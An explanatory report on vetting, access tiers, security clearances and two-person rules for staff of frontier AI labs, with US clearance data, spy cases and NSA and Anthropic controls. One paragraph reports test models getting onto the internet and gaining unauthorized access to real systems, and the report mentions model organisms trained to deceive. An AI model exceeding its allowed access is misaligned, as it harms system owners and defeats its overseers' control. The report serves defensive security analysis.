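# Background checks and access tiers for staff who use frontier AI research models

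## What staff of a frontier lab can reach, and what can go wrong

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees work with internal models, which the public gets later or never. Background checks and access tiers are ways to limit what a single employee could do with these models. A background check looks into a person's identity, history and contacts. An access tier is a set of permissions tied to a stated level of checking and monitoring, so people who pass deeper checks can reach more. Governments have long used both to protect military and intelligence secrets, along with rules that limit people to what their task requires and require two people to carry out a sensitive act together.

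The staff-only period lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic has no plan to release a still stronger model.

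### Five kinds of access

Delaney and colleagues ask labs to keep separate counts of the staff who can query a model, retrain it, access its weights, or use a version with fewer safety filters. Knowledge of how the lab builds its models is also a kind of access, although no permission system records who has it.

Querying means typing requests and reading answers, or running the model as an agent that writes code and issues commands. An employee who wanted to break into another organization's network could tell a model with Mythos Preview's skills to attack it and describe the job as an authorized security test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a primer on internal deployment, gives a "rogue employee" who directly misuses an internal system as an example of an insider threat. The model stays on the lab's servers throughout, and the employee doesn't have to take anything out of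 the lab. The added danger depends on how much better the internal model is at the task than the models outsiders can already buy.

Labs also keep unsafeguarded models, usually called "helpful-only," which lack the refusals and filters that public users meet. Safety teams need them because testers can't learn how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon if it refuses to try. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing internal models, also lists models that developers train on hazardous data to find the limit of their capabilities, and "model organisms," which researchers train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the fault. The most obvious harm is that someone could use one of these models to help make a weapon. That person would only need to take the instructions out of the building, on paper or in memory, and could leave the model where it is.

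In 2026, Anthropic discovered that about 50,000 contractors had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the lesser category of weapons threat it plans for. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged messages. Anthropic then used another model to check everything people had typed in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on Anthropic's search of its own records.

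Changing a model, or the training that produces the next one, requires deeper permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that outside customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, while some internal users can rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its behavioral guidelines or connect it to other tools. Researchers with deeper access write the training code, choose the data and build the tests that a model has to pass. One of them could slip corrupt examples into the training data so that later models inherit a flaw, then alter the test that would have caught it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. It also happens entirely inside the lab, so a system that monitors outgoing files would miss it.

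Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model themselves. RAND, the US research organization, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that stealing weights gives an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them." The thief can retrain the model to remove its safety measures, and the developer cannot monitor the thief's use or cut off access. But the thief must first move a large amount of data out of the developer's systems. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report that it limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes a copy of several terabytes slower to extract and easier to spot.

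Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training or running models more efficient or more capable, offer no such means of control. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, that some of them can be passed on in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An employee could explain a training method to a rival over dinner, from memory, without taking any files from the lab.

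The loss could still be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who obtained two years' worth of methods would need about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated the human routes, such as recruiting an employee or exploiting sloppy procedure, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

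All of this access becomes more valuable when the internal model does AI research itself. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's own test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The score doesn't mean that the model has replaced most of the staff, and the company estimates that its research has sped up by less than a factor of two. But a research model needs the lab's code, training systems and computing power for experiments, so anyone who misdirects the model can use them too. Someone who stole a copy could also use it to speed up research elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues expect labs to become more reluctant to sell such models, since a sale would help competitors. The most capable systems would then be available only to staff for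 longer.

### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes engineers who have left and contractors who never worked on site.

A malicious insider intends to do harm or to profit from it. In January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets and giving them to China. Malicious insiders can be motivated by money, a grudge, ideology or loyalty to a foreign government, and some already have a plan when they take the job.

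A coerced insider also acts deliberately, but under pressure from somebody else. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that OpenAI trains its staff to expect such pressure. Mint republished the report after the arrest of an OpenAI employee over a hidden recording device. In one training scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground and befriends an employee there. Others involve offers of money or seduction. A security consultant told the reporters that intruders may also be looking for personal secrets to use as blackmail. A coerced employee may have passed every check honestly when hired.

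CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides carelessness into negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, and accidents. Anthropic had two such lapses in March 2026. A misconfigured publishing system released information about Mythos Preview before the company was ready, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by mistake. As precautions, OpenAI tells staff to wipe their whiteboards, use privacy screens on trains and leave the company logo at home. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an academic overview, recommends better training and procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and stronger engagement with workers to prevent negligence. A background check does little to prevent either, because a spotless record doesn't show whether someone will set a server's permissions correctly.

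Misuse by a person also differs from misbehavior by the model. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had deliberately used Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which models being tested without cyber safeguards got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Vetting the testers more closely would not have stopped the models, although Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes treating AI systems as insiders in their own right. The two problems do overlap. Someone misconfigured the test environment, and Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right permissions could steer an internal system toward harm,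 either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

### What the four measures do

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history, contacts and conduct before and during access. A lab might confirm past employment, look for criminal convictions and ask about ties to a foreign government. Because vetting assesses the person, it applies to all five kinds of access. It matters most for algorithmic insights, since a lab can't make someone forget a method after revoking their access. Its weakness is that a threat can develop after the checks are done. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells insider-risk software and so stands to benefit from this view, told the Journal that under the traditional approach, employers verify who someone is and then trust what they do. Continuous vetting is meant to catch later threats by continuing automated checks after access begins.

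Need-to-know means that even a trusted person sees only what their current task requires. Organizations apply it through compartments, each a named body of information with its own list of authorized people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this division as the central principle for protecting insights, because it means fewer devices hold them and fewer people know all of them. A lab can apply the same rule to querying, by opening an internal model to one team at a time, or to unsafeguarded models, by reserving them for the people who test them. The rule does not stop people from misusing what they legitimately need, such as a virologist on the testing team who has access to the unsafeguarded model.

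The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. The rule suits copying weights and changing a model because a system can block these distinct actions until a second person approves. Requiring a second approval for every query would stop a lab's work, and a lab cannot apply the rule to conversations outside work. The rule also fails if the two people collude or the second approves without checking the request.

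A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The holder still needs a reason to see a particular document. Most of what a frontier lab owns isn't classified, so a clearance doesn't by itself grant or deny access to it, but a lab could investigate the staff who handle its weights or its most valuable insights to the same standard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting only at their strongest protection levels, and they doubt that companies could implement every measure at those levels without government help.

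Vetting estimates whether a person deserves trust, while need-to-know and the two-person rule limit the damage when that estimate is wrong. A security clearance is a government's estimate, though the clearance system also restricts people who have passed. Delaney and colleagues make much the same distinction, grouping vetting under an insider's motive, and access controls and joint approval under opportunity. A lab can test its access controls by hiring a team to attack them, but it can't easily count the spies who have passed its vetting. Delaney and colleagues judge that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from insiders, and they single out foreign agents as hard to catch.

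Controls on opportunity are also limited, because some staff need access to do their work. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that its security standard for its most capable models did not extend to "sophisticated insiders." It defines these as any insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time, so the term covers many more people than trained spies. The lab depends most on having judged these people correctly, because their jobs bring them closest to the weights.

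## The US security clearance system

The US government vets far more people for access to secrets than any lab does. On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process and produced the report, hasn't published a later edition. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, puts the "national security population" at about 5.4 million in October 2022, but that figure also includes people who are eligible only for sensitive jobs.

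Clearances come in three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much harm a leak could do. In 2019, about 1.4 million people were eligible for access at the Top Secret level.

### From sponsorship to a decision

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A defense contractor that wants an engineer to work with Top Secret data must sponsor her, and it can do so only if the company itself has a facility clearance. To get one, the company needs a government agency or another cleared contractor to confirm that it has classified work to do, and it must show that foreign owners can't control its decisions. A frontier AI lab with no classified work therefore couldn't get clearances for its staff through this system, however valuable its model weights.

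In 2019, contractors made up about 1.03 million of the people eligible for access to classified information, nearly a quarter of the total. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, says it oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, an explainer on the job site ClearedJobs.Net. DCSA also carries out about 95% of federal background investigations.

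The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, which covers her past homes, jobs, debts, drug use and arrests, along with her foreign contacts, travel and financial interests. According to FEDCAS (2019), a consultancy, the form has no questions about facts that might make a foreign tie less concerning. Applicants have to volunteer those in the comment fields. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime, while an honest mistake usually just causes a delay. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting, reports that investigators sent back 2.9% of forms between April and June 2026, and that these took an average of 12.5 days to fix (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026).

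The job determines how deep the investigation goes. The government is replacing five investigation tiers with three. The Moderate tier covers Confidential and Secret clearances. The High tier covers Top Secret, compartmented intelligence and the Energy Department's "Q" access, which includes nuclear weapons data. Investigators collect criminal, credit, employment and education records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. The FBI began using the new standards in April 2026, and the other investigating agencies have until the end of fiscal 2027 to adopt them.

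An applicant may be able to start work before the investigation ends. Roughly 80% of people in federal vetting don't have to wait for a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Some people approved this way are later refused a clearance. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a review of the public data for ClearedJobs.Net, describes 486 contractor employees whom the Pentagon refused a clearance in 2017. Of these, 165 already had interim clearances, and 151 of that group had undisclosed problems that the early checks had missed.

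When the investigation is complete, an adjudicator weighs the file against Security Executive Agent Directive 4, known as SEAD-4, which took effect in June 2017. It has 13 guidelines:

- A: allegiance to the United States
- B: foreign influence
- C: foreign preference
- D: sexual behavior
- E: personal conduct
- F: financial considerations
- G: alcohol consumption
- H: drug involvement and substance misuse
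- I: psychological conditions
- J: criminal conduct
- K: handling protected information
- L: outside activities
- M: use of information technology

Damaging information about an applicant doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether someone could use the conduct to pressure the applicant, and several other factors. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

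Suppose the engineer's parents live in Shenyang, where her brother works for a state-owned telecoms company. She calls her parents every week and sends them $4,000 a year. She has never broken a security rule, but under Guideline B the adjudicator still has to judge whether a foreign government could exploit her family ties.

It matters a great deal that her family is in China, because Chinese intelligence services recruit people with technical knowledge and the Chinese state can threaten people who live there. The same family in Ottawa would probably raise little concern. Her parents alone probably create a "heightened risk" of exploitation. Her brother makes the case harder, since officials could threaten his job or use him as a go-between.

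The engineer must then show why the risk is acceptable. She can point to 15 years in the United States, a husband and children who are citizens, and a house and savings in the country. She can also show that she sends little money and that she reported her contacts fully. She can't claim that the contact is casual, because she calls every week. If her only relatives in China were retired parents, an adjudicator might accept that she would put the United States first in any conflict. Her brother's job at a state company makes a refusal more likely. DCSA sometimes grants eligibility with conditions, for example to an applicant with debts, but this option isn't available for foreign influence.

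If DCSA's adjudicators don't approve a contractor's employee, the employee receives a "statement of reasons" and can answer it in writing or ask for a hearing. An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals then decides. The losing side can appeal to a board that checks the decision for errors and doesn't take new evidence. The courts offer little help after that, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

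Judges have decided foreign-influence cases both for and against applicants. The Department of Defense (2018) ruled against an applicant who had chosen a decision on the written record. The Department of Defense (2017) ruled in favor of another, who had ties to Afghanistan and asked for a hearing, although that case concerned sensitive information that wasn't classified. Two cases are too few to show whether the hearing affected the outcome. In February 2026, Foreman (2026) rejected the government's claim that an applicant, who had no lawyer, preferred a foreign country, but still found the foreign-influence concerns unresolved (*ISCR Case No. 24-02253*).

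### What a clearance gives access to

A security clearance makes an engineer eligible for access to classified information but doesn't grant that access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and whoever controls the information must agree that she needs it for her work. In 2019, 1,294,181 people had passed their vetting but had no access to classified information.

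Much of the most sensitive material has further access restrictions. Agencies divide sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, into compartments with their own code words. The engineer's program must nominate her for a compartment, and an official must approve the request. A security officer then "reads her in" by explaining what the compartment protects and having her sign another agreement. She can discuss the material only in an approved room, with people who have also been read in, and the officer reads her out when she leaves the project.

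Special access programs apply a similar approach to particular weapons, operations and technologies. The agency running one keeps its own access list, can require extra checks such as a polygraph, and can keep the program's existence secret. Two engineers with Top Secret clearances might therefore work on the same corridor and know nothing about each other's projects.

The extra steps take time. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which monitors the government's classification system, reported that contractors complained at a March 2026 meeting about the separate nomination for compartmented access. But if a lab paid for clearance-style investigations and then gave everyone who passed access to its code and research notes, it would have little protection against someone it had cleared by mistake.

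### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals, often every five years, so large debts or an arrest soon after one review could go unnoticed for years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now enrolls people in continuous vetting, which checks criminal, financial and other records and produces an alert when something changes. An investigator may then follow up.

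The alerts produce a lot of work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The department rated 92% of them low risk and 2% high risk. At DCSA, pending investigations that began with an alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

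Contractors say that unresolved alerts have stopped some employees from moving to new programs, even though they still work in trusted positions. DCSA has trouble reaching some of the people concerned, and ClearanceJobs, a job site and news outlet for cleared workers, reports that companies have no reliable timetable for a resolution. The Performance Accountability Council says the alerts regularly reveal useful information that nobody had reported. This is better than waiting five years, but the alerts only catch problems that leave a record, such as unpaid debts that appear in a credit check, and would miss an employee photographing documents at a desk.

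### Waiting times, cost and refusals

In September 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told contractors that an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The government's targets are 75 days for most High-tier cases and 40 for Moderate-tier ones. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from more complete counting, because the new averages include every case, while earlier figures usually left out the slowest tenth.

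DCSA's High-tier investigations across government averaged 82 days between April and June 2026, down from 108 the quarter before. But GAO found that the full process for initial Top Secret clearances grew longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. An applicant could wait longer for a decision on her file than for the investigation.

The size of the backlog is less certain. The Performance Accountability Council reported 121,000 pending DCSA investigations for the quarter, but its supplement put the number above 152,000. Both figures show an increase after a long fall. GAO tested 305 clearance statistics from 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. In one case Jones cites, an intelligence agency claimed to have decided 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in a quarter, but its records showed 142. GAO also found that much of the timing data published for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster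 than it was.

Reported costs also vary widely from year to year. Agencies reported spending more than $983 million on clearance investigations in fiscal 2024, in data submitted for the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). ClearanceJobs compared this with $1.5 billion in 2021, $714 million in 2022 and $300 million in 2023. Because of this variation, it is risky to estimate a lab's costs from any single year.

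The Pentagon rarely denies or revokes clearances. In fiscal 2021, its adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials or revocations, or 0.22%. Some of those cases weren't about clearances, so the rate is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances. Rates at ten unnamed intelligence agencies ranged from 0% to 5.9% in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. Low rates don't necessarily mean lenient vetting, because some agencies reject people earlier in hiring and don't count them as clearance denials.

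Financial problems are the usual reason for denying a clearance. They figured in 378 of the 486 contractor denials from 2017, and foreign influence figured in 33, though some cases involved several concerns. However, ODNI named foreign influence as the most common single cause of delays longer than a year at intelligence agencies in 2017. Most people with foreign relatives who have trouble with the system may therefore face a long wait rather than a denial.

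### Three insiders who passed

Nobody knows how many people with clearances have been spies or leakers without being caught, so low refusal rates are not necessarily reassuring. The known cases show where vetting can fail.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He betrayed many operations, and the Soviets executed at least ten of the agency's sources. Ames passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, although his government salary was less than $70,000. A colleague reported his sudden wealth that year, but the agency's inquiry moved slowly, and officials too readily believed the story that his wife's family was rich. The FBI arrested him in 1994, five years after the colleague's report.

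Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph in his 25 years there. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, raised suspicions about him in 1990, and the bureau didn't follow up. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and nobody routinely checked such searches. Meanwhile, investigators looking for the mole spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, whom the CIA put on leave.

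Jack Teixeira, an information technology specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and was soon sharing classified intelligence with friends on Discord, a chat service. Prosecutors later disclosed that his high school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats. The people who vetted him either missed the suspension or didn't consider it disqualifying.

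Teixeira showed clearer signs once he was at work. Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him the next month to stop looking into material he didn't need. A colleague saw him viewing unrelated intelligence again in January 2023. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that some members of his unit deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials. His job was to maintain the network, but he could also read the intelligence on it, so he could break the need-to-know rule without hacking into anything.

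Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira all passed their initial vetting before they began to betray secrets. Better entry checks might have kept Teixeira out, but they couldn't have caught Ames, who hadn't yet started spying. Continuous vetting might have exposed Ames through his finances if it had covered his bank accounts and someone had acted on the alert. The best evidence against Hanssen and Teixeira was in the workplace, in their database searches and in what colleagues saw.

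### Why rare spies are hard to find

If almost everyone is honest, even careful screening with a small error rate among honest people produces far more false alarms than there are spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, shows this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies.

A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, while someone answers questions. For its example, the council assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Examiners can choose how strong a response counts as a failure. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies also fails 1,598 honest people. A higher threshold fails only 39 honest people, but lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

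The same error rates can be applied to a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, 3 of whom are malicious insiders. The results for this lab are averages, so they include fractions of a person.

| Workforce and setting | Spies or malicious insiders who fail | Who pass | Honest people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 people, sensitive test | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
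| 10,000 people, strict test | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 21 |
| 5,000-person lab, sensitive test | 2.4 | 0.6 | 799 | 1 in 334 |
| 5,000-person lab, strict test | 0.6 | 2.4 | 20 | 1 in 34 |

With the sensitive test, the lab would have to investigate about 800 people, or 16% of its staff, and would still have a 49% chance of missing at least one of the three malicious insiders. With the strict test, it would have to investigate only about 20 people but would have a 51% chance of missing all three. For a test that catches 80% of the insiders to be right about half of the people it flags, it could wrongly flag only two or three of the 4,997 honest employees. That false-positive rate is about 330 times lower than that of the council's sensitive test.

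Screeners can use more than one test. Suppose the lab gave the 800 people a second test that was just as accurate and independent of the first. About 130 would fail again, including roughly two of the insiders. A third test would leave 22 people, each with a 1 in 14 chance of being a malicious insider. That group is far more manageable, but each test misses some insiders, and by then the lab would have let through nearly half of them. Real checks also tend to miss the same people, so repeated testing would probably do less well than this.

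There is no good estimate of how often a background investigation flags a spy or an honest person, but the same arithmetic applies to it as to a polygraph. At the Pentagon's pooled refusal rate of 0.22%, a lab of 5,000 would refuse about 11 people. Those refusals would have to be remarkably precise to catch even two of the lab's three malicious insiders, and most real refusals concern money. A lab could refuse anyone with a close relative in China, but it would then turn away many honest researchers for each spy it caught, if it caught any.

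The council called the evidence on polygraph accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak," and warned that officials might have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees to catch a few threats. Congress told the Department of Energy to take the findings into account when it revised its polygraph program. The department was still using polygraph screening when *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) set out options ranging from expanding it to ending it.

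Defenders of screening reasonably reply that counting captured spies misses much of what the system does. Someone who expects an investigation may never apply, and someone who expects questions about foreign contacts may turn down an approach from a foreign agent. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably deter some violations and prompt some admissions, because people believe the machine works. It also warned that officials who share this belief may trust a passed test too much, as the CIA's experience with Ames suggests. Nobody can count the people whom screening deters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

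After the investigation, clearance holders must also report foreign travel, close foreign contacts and worrying behavior by colleagues. These reports can reveal things that no database contains, but they depend on people speaking up, and in Teixeira's unit people stayed silent. The threat of prison adds to the pressure to follow the rules. Ames and Hanssen received life sentences, and Teixeira received 15 years. The engineer could go to prison for lying on her form, even before she had access to classified information.

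A private lab could copy the reporting duties in its employment contracts, and trade-secret law already covers theft. But an employee who lies on a company questionnaire usually risks losing a job rather than going to prison. A lab that copied only the investigation would therefore deter malicious insiders less than the government does, and even the government took nearly nine years to catch Ames.

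## The two-person rule at the NSA and at Anthropic

Edward Snowden, a contractor, maintained computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Between August 2012 and May 2013, while working in Hawaii, he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. He gave some of them to journalists, who began publishing in June 2013. Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and, like Teixeira a decade later, could access the intelligence on the network he worked on.

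System administrators keep an organization's computers running, so they need permissions that ordinary users don't have. The NSA's administrators had passwords that let them bypass the controls on other users. Snowden's job included moving large amounts of data, so copying files didn't look unusual, and he didn't need anyone else's approval to do it.

General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, told a House committee on June 18, 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators and that a growing number were contractors, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). He soon announced a "two-man rule." An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*,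 quotes Alexander's warning that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier cites a precedent from the Navy, which started requiring two people to handle encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold such keys to the Soviet Union.

The second remedy was to have fewer administrators. The Washington Times (2013) reported that in August 2013 Alexander said the NSA would cut 90% of these posts over the coming years and let automated cloud systems do the work.

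### What the inspector general found

Congress later told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General to check what the NSA had done. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), stayed secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

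After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 security measures, and in June 2015 it told Congress it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven that dealt with "privileged users," meaning administrators and others with more access than normal work requires. They visited the agency's headquarters and sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

The NSA had fully carried out two of the seven measures. It had sorted administrators into tiers with different permissions, and it had counted them and removed privileges from people who didn't need them. It had partly carried out two more, the two-person rule for data centers and machine rooms and a requirement that administrators prove their identity in two ways. It had failed to carry out the other three: using software to monitor all privileged users, reducing the number of those users, and reducing the number of "data transfer agents," the people allowed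 to move files with removable media such as USB drives.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites. The NSA had no guidance on who should hold the keys. The audit covered only two-person access to rooms, and the government blacked out most of the list of 40 measures, so outsiders can't tell how far the NSA applied the rule to administrators who worked from outside those rooms, as Snowden could.

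The attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. Before the leak, the NSA didn't know how many it had. Officials had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. After the leak, the agency took privileges away from one group, made its members reapply, and reported the outcome as a reduction. The total then rose steadily. Something similar happened with data transfer agents, whose original list had become corrupted. In early 2014 the NSA asked them all to reapply, compared the number of requests with an estimate it couldn't support, and declared the reduction complete. The number of agents rose over the next year.

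FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a trade-press summary, says the NSA reduced its number of administrators. The audit only partly supports this, because the wider group of privileged users grew. The government redacted the figures, so the audit doesn't show whether Alexander's 90% cut happened.

A senior NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had put acting quickly ahead of working out which risks mattered most. The agency didn't assess those risks until April 2016, almost three years after the leak. The NSA replied that it had needed to move fast and that no plan can remove every insider threat. The auditors accepted both points and agreed that the agency had reduced some of the danger, but didn't change their findings. They hadn't chosen their four sites at random, so conditions at other sites may have been better or worse.

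### How much a second person helps

Suppose 200 people can each copy an organization's most valuable files, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are honest is 0.999^200, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance that at least one is corrupt and could steal the files if one person can act alone.

Under a two-person rule, a thief needs a corrupt partner. The chance of exactly one corrupt person among the 200 is about 16.4%, and the chance of two or more is about 1.7%. The rule therefore cuts the risk by roughly 90%, without anyone having to identify the corrupt people.

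The benefit depends on the assumption that 1 person in 1,000 is corrupt. If 1 person in 100 were corrupt, the chance of at least one among the 200 would be 87% and the chance of at least two would be 60%, so the rule would help much less. The rule works best when nearly everyone is trustworthy, so it can't replace vetting.

The calculation also assumes that one person being corrupt doesn't make the other more likely to be. A foreign intelligence service that knows about the rule will look for two recruits, or ask its first recruit to find the second. Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend to spy with him. Couples, close friends and people who share a grievance are more likely than two strangers to become corrupt together.

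The rule can also fail when everyone is honest. Someone who approves 30 routine requests a week will probably stop reading them closely. And most organizations need a way around the rule in emergencies, because an engineer trying to fix a failed system at 3 a.m. may not find anyone awake to approve the repair.

The table gives a lone corrupt person a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the rule in each of these ways. It assumes a single attempt and uses unrounded figures.

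| Situation | Chance that someone can steal the files |
|---|---:|
| No rule, so one corrupt person is enough | 18.1% |
| Two corrupt people needed | 1.7% |
| A lone corrupt person has a 10% chance of recruiting a partner | 3.4% |
| Honest colleagues approve 10% of requests without checking | 3.4% |
| 20 of the 200 people can bypass the rule in an emergency | 3.4% |
| All three weaknesses together | 6.2% |

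Any one of the weaknesses roughly doubles the risk that remains under the rule. All three together raise it to about a third of what it would be without the rule. Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If colleagues approve 10% of requests unread, and a refusal has no consequences, someone who submits ten bad requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An organization can prevent this by investigating refusals, but people may then hesitate to refuse a colleague.

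How the second person is chosen matters even more. The 1.7% figure assumes that two corrupt people can identify each other and choose to work together. A thief who can choose an accomplice as the second person will get approval every time, but if a computer picks at random from the other 199 people, the chance of getting that accomplice on a given request is only 1 in 199. The drawback of random selection is that a stranger from another team may not understand the request well enough to see what is wrong with it. A teammate would understand it but would find it harder to say no.

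Cutting the number of people with access does more than any of these refinements. With 20 authorized people instead of 200, the chance that at least two are corrupt falls from 1.7% to about 0.02%, because the number of possible pairs falls from 19,900 to 190. Alexander's plan to cut administrators by 90% would have had this effect if the NSA had carried it out in full.

Schneier also argues in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defense is to need fewer trusted people, and he warns that two-person control can double personnel costs. Doubling is plausible where two people must stand in the same room for a whole shift, but approving requests takes less time. If 200 engineers each made one request a week and each approval took 10 minutes, the approvals would take about 33 hours, or most of one person's working week. If the second person had to spend an hour reading the engineer's code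 and commands for each request, the lab would need five people working on approvals full time.

### Anthropic's controls on model weights

Anthropic adopted a version of the rule to protect model weights. Its plans appear in the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments first published in September 2023 and revised several times since (Anthropic, 2023). In October 2024 the company said it intended to replace standing access to weights with temporary permission that staff would request each time they needed it. It also planned several internal clearance levels, a program to encourage staff to report insider risks, and fake model weights as bait for thieves. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

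The policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the two-person rule works. An employee who needs access to model weights first proves their identity with a physical security key, then writes a justification. A second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

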